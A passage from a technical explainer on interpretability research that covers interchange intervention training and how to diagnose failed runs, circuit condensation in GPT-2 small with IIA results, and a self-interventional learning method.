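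IIT is still partly exposed to this problem because it moves the flexibility from the mapping into the weights. The layers below the aligned state can learn almost any code for a variable, and the layers above can learn to decode it. A large network can therefore probably learn many algorithms that give the right outputs, so a successful run is weak evidence that its algorithm is the best one for the task, or the one an ordinary network would use. Researchers who try several locations and report the best are also choosing an alignment after seeing results. Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For the six BERT layers that Geiger and colleagues tried, this would widen the margin of error on 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 5.2 percentage points. Testing the chosen location on new input pairs would also work.

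### Why a run can fail

A low IIA after training has at least five possible causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one is responsible. To tell them apart, one can change one part of the set-up at a time:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Move the alignment | IIA rises at another location |
| Too little capacity | Widen the aligned state, or add layers before or after it | IIA rises with size |
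| Poor input pairs | Keep the number of pairs but choose them differently | IIA rises on the same test swaps |
| Optimization | Change the random start, step size or loss weights | Some runs succeed |
| An algorithm the architecture cannot learn | Train another causal model with the same outputs | The other causal model succeeds under the same conditions |

The input pairs are the easiest thing to check first, because checking them requires no new training. If IIA is high on the training pairs and low on new ones, as in the digit task without typed swaps, the network has learned the swaps it was trained on, and the training pairs probably leave something out. If IIA is low even on the training pairs, missing combinations are unlikely to be the main problem. It also helps to score separately the swaps that should change the output, as in the 2021 analysis of BERT.

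Location and capacity are harder to separate, because moving an alignment also changes how many layers can compute the variable and how many can use it. The failures in BERT's early layers could therefore reflect too few layers before the alignment to compute the variable, and those in ResNet's later layers too few after it to use the variable, rather than unsuitable locations. Adding layers before the aligned state in BERT and after it in ResNet, while keeping that state fixed, would test this.

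Training is certain to fail at some locations, such as GPT-2's state at the second of three numbers when the variable depends on the third. A quick check is to change an input that the variable depends on and see whether the state at the chosen location changes. If it never does, training at that location cannot succeed.

Low IIA can also result from using a mapping with too little capacity in the test. Sutter and colleagues tested a small network against an algorithm that stores the first of four inputs and then computes the answer. IIA stayed around 50% even with their non-linear mapping. Further experiments suggested that the network held the first input but the mapping was too small to extract it.

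Training in stages can show whether a run failed because of optimization. The researcher first trains the layers below the alignment to write a fixed code for the variable into the aligned state, then freezes them and trains the rest on swaps. If both stages succeed, suitable weights exist and ordinary IIT failed to find them. If the first stage fails, the difficulty lies in computing the variable at that place. If only the second fails, the later layers may be unable to use the code, or the frozen layers may have discarded something else the algorithm needs. Optimization is worth suspecting early, since Anders and Garriga-Alonso got a failing loss to converge by changing a single Adam setting.

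Failed runs alone can't show that an architecture is unable to learn an algorithm, because another random start might succeed. In some cases, a mathematical argument can show this. For instance, the glucose network can't match its simulator exactly because it never receives the patients' 51 constants. Hand-written or compiled weights that implement the algorithm prove that the architecture can represent it. If training stays near that solution when it starts there but never reaches it from random weights, the algorithm is hard to learn by gradient descent.

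### Condensing a circuit in GPT-2

Networks can also come to fit a causal model better without training on it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, further trains existing language models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. For GPT-2 small and name prediction, the process starts from all 2,041 connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output, and repeats four steps:

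1. Rank the remaining connections with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%. A cut connection carries its value from a second prompt with a different correct answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced network gives the same output probabilities as the original model. The original weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is within five percentage points of its starting value and the model's perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try a smaller one.

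The final circuit for GPT-2 has a median of 58 connections over three runs. The training never uses the algorithm that researchers had previously worked out for this task. Senthil Kumar used that algorithm only afterwards, to test the result with 200 pairs of prompts per run. The comparison is with a circuit of similar accuracy found in GPT-2 without changing its weights, and with the complete unmodified model:

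| Variable swapped | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name to suppress (intermediate) | 93.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Which name to output | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Random connections, as a control | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Only the test on the intermediate variable distinguishes the three versions of the model. Copying the output of the heads that write the final name is an easy test for any version, because that output almost determines the answer. With 200 swaps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 points, which puts the condensed circuit above 83.4% and the frozen circuit below 83.1%. Even with this cautious bound, these two ranges narrowly avoid overlapping, but the ranges for the frozen circuit and the unmodified model overlap.

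Part of the improvement may come from size, because a smaller circuit has fewer other routes that could carry the original name past the swap. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the same number of connections as the condensed circuit, it stopped working in two of the three runs. In the third, its IIA was 84.5%, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit. This suggests that changing the weights also helps, but the evidence is a single usable comparison.

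The final test of a network trained with IIT uses the same kind of swaps as its training, whereas the test swaps here were new. The test is not entirely independent of training, because the adapter learned to work with values from a second prompt on the cut connections. But the training never specified what the heads for the intermediate variable should represent, so it can't simply have taught the network the expected response.

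The condensed circuits are modestly less accurate on the task than the original models. The condensed GPT-2 circuit gets about 94% of new name-prediction examples right, while the full model got about 98% on validation data. Across the eight models in the study, median accuracy on this task is 97.8% for the condensed circuits and 99.6% for the originals. Performance on other text suffers more. Across all models and four tasks, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9% even with every connection restored, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven points. The median run took about three hours on one A100 card, and the fastest, on GPT-2, took about 20 minutes.

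The condensed circuit also omits part of the mechanism that researchers had described. It contains a median of 24 attention heads, including 17 of the 26 with published roles. Three of the missing heads are backups for other heads. Removing backups probably makes the circuit respond more cleanly to swaps, but it also makes the circuit a less complete description of the original GPT-2.

### Learning from interventions without a causal model

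Condensation still relies on a published algorithm to test what the remaining heads do. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* proposes *self-interventional learning*, which uses no causal model of the task. The system disables or replaces its own components, records how its performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results to estimate the effects of interventions the system hasn't tried. The predictor learns to match the recorded response to each intervention, whereas IIT uses a causal model to supply the correct response.

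In an artificial network whose structure the experimenter knew but the learner did not, increasing the number of paired interventions from 4 to 56 lowered the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate control, shuffling which result belonged to which intervention raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictor had learned more than the typical size of an effect. The method recognized components that could replace one another, but it did not reliably recognize those that matter only in combination. It also made an image classifier no more robust than a direct search for repairs did with the same budget.
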